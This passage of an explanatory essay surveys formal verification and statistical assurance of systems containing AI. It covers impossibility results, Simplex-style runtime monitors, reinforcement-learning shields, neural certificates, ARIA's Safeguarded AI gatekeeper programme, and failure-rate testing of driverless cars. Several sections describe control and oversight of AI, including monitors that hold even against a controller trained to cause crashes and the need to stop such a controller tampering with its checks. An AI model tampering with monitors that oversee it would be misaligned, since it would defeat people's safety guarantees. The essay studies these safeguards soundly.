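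This argument assumes that the verifier receives only the answers to its queries. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system as its input, and her measure of speed refers to the size of the parameters. A verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05 and finish immediately, with no errors. A verifier limited to queries can also do well if it is given the boundary, by testing x = 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 means that θ is 0.05 or more, so only the case of exactly 0.05 remains in doubt. Agarwal's lower bound on the number of missed systems avoids this by placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its queries, but engineers normally state a specification before they check a system against it.

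So the statistical argument does not apply to verifiers that read parameters. The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P does not equal NP, because the computational argument is then enough to prove it. If P did equal NP, a verifier that read the parameters could be sound, complete and fast for linear limits, contrary to Agarwal's claim that the statistical barrier would remain.

In an experiment, Agarwal trained the small network mentioned above to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region, then applied interval bound propagation, which carries a range of values through the network layer by layer. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but for the whole region it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the method uses the network's weights, and each box it certifies covers infinitely many inputs.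 Its failure on the whole region may come from loose bounds. The network may also really output less than 0.5 somewhere, since it was accurate on only 95% of the grid points on which she tested it.

The statistical argument does matter for an outside auditor who can send prompts to a company's model but cannot see its weights. However many prompts the auditor tries, the model could behave differently on the next one. Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result for systems that change over time: a system can pass every check at every stage and still always misbehave on some unchecked input. His proof likewise defines the verifier's verdict as depending only on behaviour at finitely many inputs. He then claims that every verifier that finishes must be limited in this way, but the braking proof is a counterexample because it covers every permitted speed and distance.

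### Certainty against scope

The philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to put the conflict into a single formula. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, defines the certainty of a system M as

C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)]

Here f(x) is the system's output for input x, Spec(x) is the correct output, and "sup" selects the highest probability of error over all inputs. This "certainty" is worst-case reliability and not a degree of belief. Scope is

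S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

I and O are the sets of possible inputs and outputs, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the set, the measure of simplicity that Legg and Hutter use. Floridi conjectures that for every "sufficiently expressive" system

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

where k is a constant between 0 and 1, the same for all systems. A perfectly reliable system could then have a scope of at most k, and any system with a wider scope would sometimes err. Floridi presents this as an open question, and says that if forced to choose he would expect an empirical regularity, neither proved nor refuted.

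*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) refutes the formula as published. In one standard version of K, every program is at least one bit long, so every system has a scope of at least 2. But the inequality requires a scope below 2 for any system with a certainty of one half or more. If it held, no system could be right even half the time on its worst input. Floridi's own example of a reliable device with a narrow scope, a calculator for single-digit arithmetic, violates the inequality.

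For the other standard version of K, Immediato constructs a counterexample. The set of outputs can be as complicated as you like, any rule can be defined as the correct one, and the system follows that rule. Its certainty is 1 and its scope has no upper limit, so choosing a larger k would not save the conjecture. Floridi never defines "sufficiently expressive", so he could define it to exclude such systems. Immediato answers that this would also exclude the finite systems the conjecture is meant to describe.

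The refutation is sound, but its counterexample is correct by construction, so it is little evidence about whether a car can be reliable in city traffic. A deeper problem is that the definitions measure scope with K, which depends on how hard a set is to describe, not how much it contains. A short program can describe the set of all possible one-megapixel photographs, while a random selection of a thousand of them needs about 24 billion bits. By this measure, a system that accepts any such photograph can have a much smaller scope than one that accepts only those thousand. The definition of certainty is also very severe, since a deterministic system that makes a mistake on one input has a certainty of 0, the same as one that is always wrong.

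No proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared, and a repaired version would need different measures. Floridi agrees with Alberto Messina's suggestion that Shannon's measure of information would be preferable to K. In an earlier critique, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), Immediato found the underlying intuition compelling but objected to its formal version. Floridi's practical advice does not depend on the formula. He recommends a small verified core, such as a braking controller, surrounded by learned components that handle camera images and other unstructured data. This is close to Lee's proposal to limit what an AI can do.

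### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a safety guarantee can still hold after a system changes its own program. He represents self-modification as a rule, Φ, that takes a program and returns its next version. He proves that for some such rules, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, which applies because keeping the same safety status is a property of a program's behaviour, as long as programs that behave alike have next versions that behave alike.

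He then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if it is told that the current version is safe. His example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ turns every program into one that answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The difficulty in the theorem comes from not knowing whether the current program is safe.

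The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose a system's answer to the input 0 is the text of some arbitrary program, and the next version answers an input y only if that program is still running after y steps. The next version then answers every input if and only if the program never stops. Predicting whether the next version is safe therefore requires solving the halting problem, even when the current version is known to be safe.

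So no general method can predict the safety of systems that may rewrite themselves in any way. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if a system can choose only from a small set of permitted changes, though he says this reduces its capacity for self-improvement. Developers could also accept only changes with a safety proof. His broader claim, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can stay certified, is too strong. A car whose driving algorithm keeps learning behind a fixed braking controller is a counterexample.

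Yampolskiy also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor must be just as general and so just as hard to verify. But Kang and Kim point out that a computer can check a proposed proof within a number of steps known in advance, whatever produced it. A simple program can therefore check a safety proof supplied by a much more capable system. Yampolskiy's regress remains, but it ends with one fixed program that people must trust, and they can keep that program small and examine it closely.

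### Building from provable parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024 preprint, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no method can check every possible AI. They conclude that developers should build AIs only from a finite set of components and operations already proved to have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. Developers could still build infinitely many systems this way. For example, a network meant to output a probability may still produce numbers below 0 or above 1 after training. Adding a final step that clips the output guarantees that it lies between 0 and 1, whatever the network has learned.

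Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. An ordinary feedforward network always does, because it performs a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. A language model running in a loop as an agent may never stop, so they propose a hard limit on its number of steps. Stopping makes it decidable whether a system is aligned but, as they note, does not make the system aligned. Finding the answer may still take far too much computation.

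Gumbau Mezquita objects that this works for only one finite machine at a time. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds for finite machines of every size, and a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them. This objection no longer applies if developers limit the system's memory, because the number of possible machines is then finite. His objection about the computation required is harder to answer, since checking even one finite machine can be impractical.

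A proof also does not require the system to stop, since the braking controller's invariant holds for a drive of any length. If a program were guaranteed to stop, every question about its behaviour would be decidable in principle, but an invariant can be used to settle a single question with little computation.

To avoid exhaustive checking, Melo and colleagues propose a filter. A judge program examines each output, and if it rejects one, the filter substitutes a default output that the judge is known to accept. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge, which must express what people actually want. They also assume that every input has an acceptable output, which is false for a moving car that no longer has room to stop. The braking controller always reserves that room, but a filter that judged each command only by its immediate effect could approve a series of harmless-looking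 accelerations until the car no longer had room to stop.

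## The case that formal methods can certify systems containing AI

Selvaraj and colleagues proved their braking controller safe without knowing anything about the driving algorithm it supervises. Advocates of formal methods see this as a general way around both Lee's argument and the impossibility results, because engineers can often prove something about a system that contains a network without proving anything about the network's internals.

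### Simple programs that guard complicated ones

The computer scientist Lui Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program exceeds a time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, and Sha points out that it would still do so if a person did the fast sorting.

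A car's controller can't use quite the same method, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. If it could, the command is safe to carry out even though its quality is unknown. This is the basis of the Simplex architecture, which engineers first introduced to upgrade control software while it was in use. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its three parts. The advanced controller does the driving and may be a neural network. The baseline controller is simple and verified. The switching logic monitors the advanced controller and hands control to the baseline controller whenever the system is about to leave the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep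 it safe.

The proof requires three facts:

1. The system starts in the recoverable region.
2. If the baseline controller acts in the recoverable region, the system stays there.
3. The switching logic accepts a proposed action only if every state that could follow, according to the system model, is also in the region.

Each cycle therefore starts and ends in the recoverable region, whichever controller is acting, so being in the region is an invariant. The argument uses no facts about how the advanced controller works, so it would still hold if the controller's weights changed every night or someone had trained it to cause crashes. However, the advanced controller must not be able to tamper with the other two parts. Sha says engineers have to verify this, along with the simple component's correctness and its ability to act in time.

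Sha's practical example of this architecture is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and was developed for the new aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary controller can handle. Sha bases his confidence in the secondary controller on its simplicity and long service, and he cites no formal proof of it.

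### A driving algorithm that always wants to accelerate

The braking controller has the same structure, as an example with a bad driving algorithm shows. The car from the earlier example can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 5, but its controller now acts only every half second, which is its reaction time. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 80 metres from a stationary queue, and the driving algorithm always proposes full acceleration.

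The car's spare room is the distance to the queue minus the stopping distance. Full braking leaves it unchanged, as in the earlier proof. Half a second of full acceleration from speed v reduces it by 0.7v + 0.35 metres. The controller accepts a proposal only if the car has at least that much spare room, which is the earlier test with its terms rearranged.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to queue (m) | Spare room (m) | Room needed to accelerate (m) | Controller's decision |
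|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 14.4 | accept |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 69.8 | 25.7 | 15.1 | accept |
| 1.0 | 22.0 | 59.0 | 10.6 | 15.8 | brake |
| 1.5 | 19.5 | 48.6 | 10.6 | 14.0 | brake |
| 2.0 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 10.6 | 12.3 | brake |
| 2.5 | 14.5 | 31.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 | accept |
| 3.0 | 15.5 | 24.1 | 0.1 | 11.2 | brake |

From then on the controller rejects every proposal, and the car stops 10 centimetres short of the queue. The ride would be uncomfortable for the passengers, since the specification doesn't cover comfort. A better driving algorithm would have slowed down smoothly and might never have triggered the controller. The proof guarantees that the car stops in time even when the network drives badly.

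### Shields for a program that learns by trial and error

The same idea can protect a system while it is learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Without protection, it may discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a runtime monitor, which they call a shield, between the learner and its environment.

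A computer constructs the shield in advance from the specification and a coarse model of the environment, which lists what could happen next but not how likely each outcome is. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The environment can make any move the model permits, the system responds with an action, and the system loses if it ever violates the specification. To find the set of safe states, the computer starts with all the states that satisfy the specification. It removes any state from which the environment could force the system out of the set, and repeats this until no such states remain. In every state that is left, the system has an action that is certain to keep it in the set.

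One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. Within these limits, the learner can search for the cheapest way to heat the water.

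The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice after the learner makes it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification in every environment that fits the model, and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next.

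In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded network, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. The shield took two seconds to construct, and its only input was which sides of the car were close to a wall. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield prevented every violation of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the learner's score. A shield that replaces unsafe choices has to stay in place after training, because the learner may still propose actions that the shield has always blocked.

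More recent software automates much of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model directly from the code of a small simulated world, such as a slippery path beside lava, so users need not write or even read the model. They can also choose how strict the shield should be. The tool cannot generate a model of a real street this way, because a street has no source code.

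### Learning inside a proof

A game with a few hundred states suits a water tank better than a car, whose speed and position vary continuously. The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for such systems, and KeYmaera X is based on it. In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, he describes an experience that influenced its design. Someone showed him a model of the European Train Control System that based a train's braking point on a few simulations. When he raised the train's speed slightly, it collided.

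Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), use a theorem in this logic to constrain a learner, a method they call justified speculative control. The verified model usually permits several actions at once. It may allow a car to brake at any time and to accelerate when there is room, for example, but it doesn't say which is better, and the learner works that out. KeYmaera X derives two quick tests from the theorem. The controller monitor tests whether the proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor tests whether the car's last movement agrees with the model's equations. In each cycle, the software does the following:

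1. It applies the model monitor to what has just happened.
2. If the movement agrees with the model, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If the movement disagrees with the model, the learner may choose any action.
4. The learner updates its behaviour using the result.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the system reaches is safe, during and after training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. They lift the restrictions after a mismatch because an inaccurate model is no longer a reliable guide to which actions are safe. But the model's inaccuracy doesn't make an arbitrary action any safer, and a cautious designer might prefer a fixed fallback then.

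Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind. After 100,000 training steps, they tested the learned behaviour from 12,848 starting positions, excluding those where even full braking could not prevent a crash. An ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them, and the learner with monitors crashed from none. The learner with monitors fell too far behind from 12,375 positions, compared with 2,284 for the ordinary learner, although Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to far fewer such cases. Only 473 starting positions with the monitors, and 72 without them, led to the car following at a good distance.

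The theorem already ruled out crashes, so the more informative result is that the protected car lost its leader 96% of the time. The ordinary learner performed so poorly that the comparison can't show how a well-trained network would drive inside the same limits. In a second test, the simulation shifted the car's relative position by two units with a probability of 5%, which violated the model, so the theorem no longer applied. The monitors still helped, as the learner with them crashed from 5 starting positions and the ordinary one from 10,561.

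A verified model can also guide the design of conventional controllers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) starts from a proof about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safety model for self-driving cars that permits a range of actions in each situation. It then derives specific controllers that stay within this range, so the proof applies to them too.

### What a monitor costs

A monitor must always allow for the worst case its proof covers. With a half-second reaction time and dry roads, the car in the example needs 54.4 metres at 20 metres per second before the controller will let it accelerate. If the proof must also hold on ice, where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 120.5 metres. On dry roads, the car would then brake 66 metres earlier than necessary, and other drivers would probably pull into the gap. A sensor that recognizes ice would solve this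 problem, but the proof would then depend on the sensor.

Some of the caution comes from the mathematics. Verifiers for continuous motion often compute a region that is sure to contain everything the system might do, and the errors in this approximation accumulate. The computed recoverable region is then smaller than the true one, and the baseline controller takes over when it doesn't need to. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem while the system is running. After an intervention, their software tries to prove that the baseline controller could have recovered from the state the advanced controller was heading for. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state to the recoverable region, and the switching logic will permit it next time. If the proof fails, the software looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to safety. They applied this method to simulated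 cars on race tracks. They also object that many papers on Simplex assume the baseline controller and the switching logic are correct, even though the guarantee depends on them.

The other main drawback is that the monitor depends on accurate inputs. Suppose the sensor in the braking example reads 20 centimetres too long, so the queue is actually 79.8 metres away at the start. The controller makes the same decisions, and the car reaches the queue while still moving at 1 metre per second. Engineers can subtract an error of known size from every reading, which restores the proof but makes the braking slightly more cautious. This correction does not work if the sensor fails to detect the queue at all.

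The experiments avoid this difficulty. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen images, but the shield took its inputs from the simulator's internal state. Fulton and Platzer assume that the learner can observe the whole state directly. As *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, their monitors work on a symbolic description of the situation, with quantities such as position and speed. A driverless car has to extract these quantities from camera images and other signals, usually with neural networks. Engineers who avoid verifying the network that proposes actions may therefore still depend on another network to locate objects for the monitor.

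Platzer told Muehlhauser that "if we cannot sense, it is virtually impossible to control anything safely", but he considers it a fallacy to think that good sensing would be enough. When his collaborators verified the controllers of a robot for skull-base surgery, they found two subtle flaws unrelated to its sensors, even though the developers had followed the best practice of the time and checked the controllers carefully.

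### Certificates that are themselves neural networks

Engineers may also want to know before deployment whether a learned controller will need correcting. Prebet and colleagues describe a way to check this with the monitor's own test. A verifier searches all the states that satisfy the invariant for one where the network would propose an action the monitor rejects. If there is none, the car can run without the monitor.

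This method requires someone to find the invariant first, which can be very difficult for a noisy system with complicated motion. Thomas Henzinger, working with Krishnendu Chatterjee, Mathias Lechner and Djordje Zikelic, proposes training a neural network to represent the invariant. His abstract for ISoLA, published beside Lee's, describes producing two networks together, one as the controller and the other as a certificate that the controller is correct.

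A certificate of this kind is a function f that assigns a number to every state. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, show that the standard types all use two kinds of condition. One requires f to stay within certain bounds in certain states. The other limits how f may change on average from one step to the next:

E[f(next state) | current state] − f(current state) ≤ l(current state)

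E is the expected value and l is the allowed change. A stochastic barrier function, which bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, has an allowed change of zero. A ranking supermartingale proves that a system will eventually reach a goal. It is never negative, and its allowed change is a fixed negative amount until the system reaches the goal.

Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops when it is 1 unit away. Each step moves it 0.01 units, forwards with probability 3/4 or backwards with probability 1/4. Its distance to the target falls by an average of 0.005 units per step, and cannot keep falling without the robot reaching its stopping point. The robot therefore gets there with probability 1, after an average of 1,800 steps.

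Here anyone can check the condition by hand. When f is a network, a verifier has to check it in every state, including the infinitely many that never occurred in training. The standard approach alternates between training and verification. Training adjusts the network until the conditions hold in a sample of states, and the verifier then searches for a state in which one of them fails. If it finds one, that state is added to the sample and training resumes. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how training found it, as long as the verifier is sound.

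*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods for finding certificates scale poorly to large or continuous systems, and proves that reinforcement learning can produce certificates as a by-product. Many learning algorithms estimate a value function V, the total reward that the system can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If each step multiplies a reward by γ, and no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). Under suitable rewards and some technical conditions, if the learned behaviour satisfies the specification with probability 1, then 1/(1 − γ) − V is a valid certificate.

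For example, if the robot earned a reward of 1 for every step at the target and γ were 0.99, the certificate would be 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, and would shrink on average as the robot approached. The theorem covers continuous systems, but Abate and colleagues tested it only on a small grid world, where they could calculate V exactly. A network's estimate of V might violate the conditions slightly, so a verifier would still have to check the estimate.

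If part of the robot's path is steeper than the model assumed and the robot slips there with probability 3/4, its distance to the target grows by an average of 0.005 per step, and the certificate is no longer valid. Giacobbe and colleagues propose a monitor that detects such errors by betting imaginary money against the certificate. In a simple version for this robot, the monitor starts with one unit and multiplies its money by 1.75 after each slip and by 0.75 after each forward step. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, as the model assumes, the bet is fair, because 1/4 × 1.75 + 3/4 × 0.75 = 1, so a growing fortune is evidence that the certificate is wrong. If the monitor raises an alarm on reaching 100 units, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, however long the robot runs.

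### From verified AI to guaranteed safe AI

These techniques belong to larger research programmes, such as the "verified AI" programme of Seshia and colleagues, which divides the work into five problems: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling the learned components, making verification fast enough, and designing systems to be correct from the start. Their approach to specification partly addresses the problem of perception. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can state precisely, let alone prove, that a network recognizes pedestrians correctly. But engineers can specify that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from other road users and objects, and then work out which of the network's mistakes would make the car break that rule. For example, missing a lorry stopped in the lane would matter, but misreading a distant billboard might not.

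They also warn against modelling the environment too pessimistically. If the model allows other vehicles to do anything, an accident is always possible and no car can be verified as safe. They recommend using probabilities where the data support them and worst-case assumptions elsewhere. They would also like software to identify the assumptions its safety depends on, so that the car can check them as it drives, but so far this has worked only in simple cases.

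*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Seshia and others, extends the approach to advanced AI in general. It calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Ammann's example of a specification, in *Safeguarded AI*, is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. A world model for a braking car takes a few lines of physics, but one for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company would be far harder to write.

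In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the boldest claim, that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argued that people could check a powerful AI's proofs without having to trust it, and that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. Both points are sound, although the second applies to the physical world only as far as the mathematical model matches it. The claim that proof is the only path is harder to defend. If control requires a guarantee and only a proof counts as one, the claim is true almost by definition. If a low enough probability of disaster also counts as control, Tegmark and Omohundro would need to show that no other kind of evidence could establish that the probability is that low.

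### ARIA's change of course

*Safeguarded AI*, from the British government's research agency ARIA, describes a £59 million programme of the same name that pursues this idea. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

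The programme has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that, shortly before applications closed, he had cancelled a competition to fund a specialized machine-learning team. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills. Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into open-source tools for modelling and proof. It also states that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

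ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that involve physical processes, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work to contain AI agents and to protect code used on millions of Android devices. The theoretical work continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active teams led by Abate and by Giacobbe, whose team is working on supermartingale certificates.

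ARIA justifies the move by citing the urgency of cyberattacks and the faster feedback that software offers. The new field also suits proofs better because software is what Lee calls an engineering model, which programmers can change until it conforms to its specification. Ammann cites a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. Proofs on that scale used to take a great deal of human labour, which she expects AI to reduce.

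Physical systems are still among the programme's longer-term goals. The design would be much like Simplex, with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller certified as a unit. Ammann expects AI agents to write most of the proofs and a small, trusted program to check them. People would then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, since a proof checker cannot be used to establish whether those are right. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

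## The case for graded confidence instead of certainty

The people who certify aircraft accept a justified belief that dangerous failures are rare enough, without a proof that they are impossible. Aviation guidance requires any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined service life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that the failure rate can therefore be no higher than about one in a billion hours, since a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

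Engineers who apply this standard to AI can agree with Lee that certainty is out of reach, because they never claim a probability of 1. But they must justify the probability they do claim, which is hard when the failure rate is very low.

### How much testing a failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of p at 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a system this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

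(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)). Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small, n must be at least about 3/p. Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running continuously. Bloomfield and Rushby use a less demanding rule, that a system with n failure-free hours behind it has an even chance of surviving another n. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives this result. Their rule still requires about 115,000 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and, in a separate paper, Bev Littlewood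 and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that testing alone cannot show that a program meets such a rate.

Establishing even a modest failure rate requires careful testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw their trials at random from the mix of situations the system will meet in service, and must recognize every failure.

### What driverless mileage can establish

Road deaths are a less extreme target than air crashes. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2025, and 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026. By the 3/p rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive 272 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the 2025 figure. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

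That mileage would be almost exactly enough if nobody had died, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. It combines them with serious injuries, and says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also only a rough basis for comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

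More common events are much easier to measure. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

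The public may want self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be nowhere near good enough. They suggest that the cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take 27 billion miles without a death, or 52 years at ten million miles a week.

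### Confidence that a design has no faults

Airliners are certified, and their record justifies it, because engineers examine how a system works as well as testing it. They analyze its hazards, check the design against its requirements and the code against the design, and sometimes formally prove properties of it. This gives them a degree of confidence, before testing starts, that the system contains no faults that could cause the failure in question.

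Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that the system has no such faults and will never fail this way. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate λ per hour. After n hours of testing without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next m hours is

[0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λ(n + m))] / [0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λn)]

Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever value of the unknown λ makes this probability lowest. With 10,000 hours of testing and 100,000 hours of service to come, that value is about one failure in 41,000 hours. It is the worst because a much less reliable system would probably have failed during the test, and a much more reliable one would probably survive in service. Even at this value, the probability of 100,000 hours without a failure is 96.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby summarize such results by saying that n hours of successful testing support a prediction of about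 10n more hours without a failure, instead of n.

Testing contributes less to this result than the multiplier suggests. Before the first test, the engineers already gave a 95% probability that the system would never fail, so 10,000 hours of testing raised the worst-case figure by only 1.4 percentage points. If they had started at 50%, the same test would have brought them to only 60%. A 3.6% chance of catastrophe would be far too high for an airliner, so the prior confidence there must be well above 95%. If the system fails even once, it has a fault and this argument no longer applies.

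The tenfold gain allows a method called bootstrapping. Only a few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the maker needs confidence for only perhaps 100,000 flight hours, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. If the year passes without a failure, those flight hours become evidence for a longer period with more aircraft. Philip Koopman has criticized bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, though Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it rests on justified prior confidence. He also notes that early passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

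Operators must also look for warning signs and stop if necessary, as American regulators did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. California took a similar step on 11 November 2026, when it barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so these incidents would not appear in the crash statistics. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's record is also hard to interpret because its software keeps changing.

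### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Another way to reach a very low failure rate is to add a second system, so that an accident requires both to fail. If each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, both fail on 1 in a million only if the failures are independent. Suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, where each system fails a tenth of the time whether or not the other does, and neither fails in clear air. Each still fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall, but both fail on 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than 1 in a million.

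In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on 27 programs written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because doing so would take as many trials as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

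In 2012 Littlewood and Rushby found a way to justify a multiplication. They considered a complex channel A, which fails on a fraction of demands, and a channel B simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults at all and so never fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the two channels never fail together.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does.
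3. B either has a fault or does not before any demand arrives, so this fact does not make a particular demand harder for A.

The probability that both channels fail on a demand is therefore at most the probability that A fails times the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Fog no longer undermines the calculation, because it can affect how often B fails but not whether B has a fault.

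A learned driving algorithm with a verified braking controller has roughly this structure. The proof makes it more likely that the controller is perfect, and the remaining 1% covers mistakes in the proof tool, the code and the assumptions about the road. However, an engineer may doubt both figures for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements or a camera that both channels share. Littlewood and Rushby give this shared doubt a probability, C, and assume that both channels fail if it is justified. With C at 1 in 10,000, the bound becomes 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.00001, or about 11 in 100,000. The shared doubt accounts for most of this total, so making either channel more reliable would barely reduce it.

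### Trusting the learned parts as little as possible

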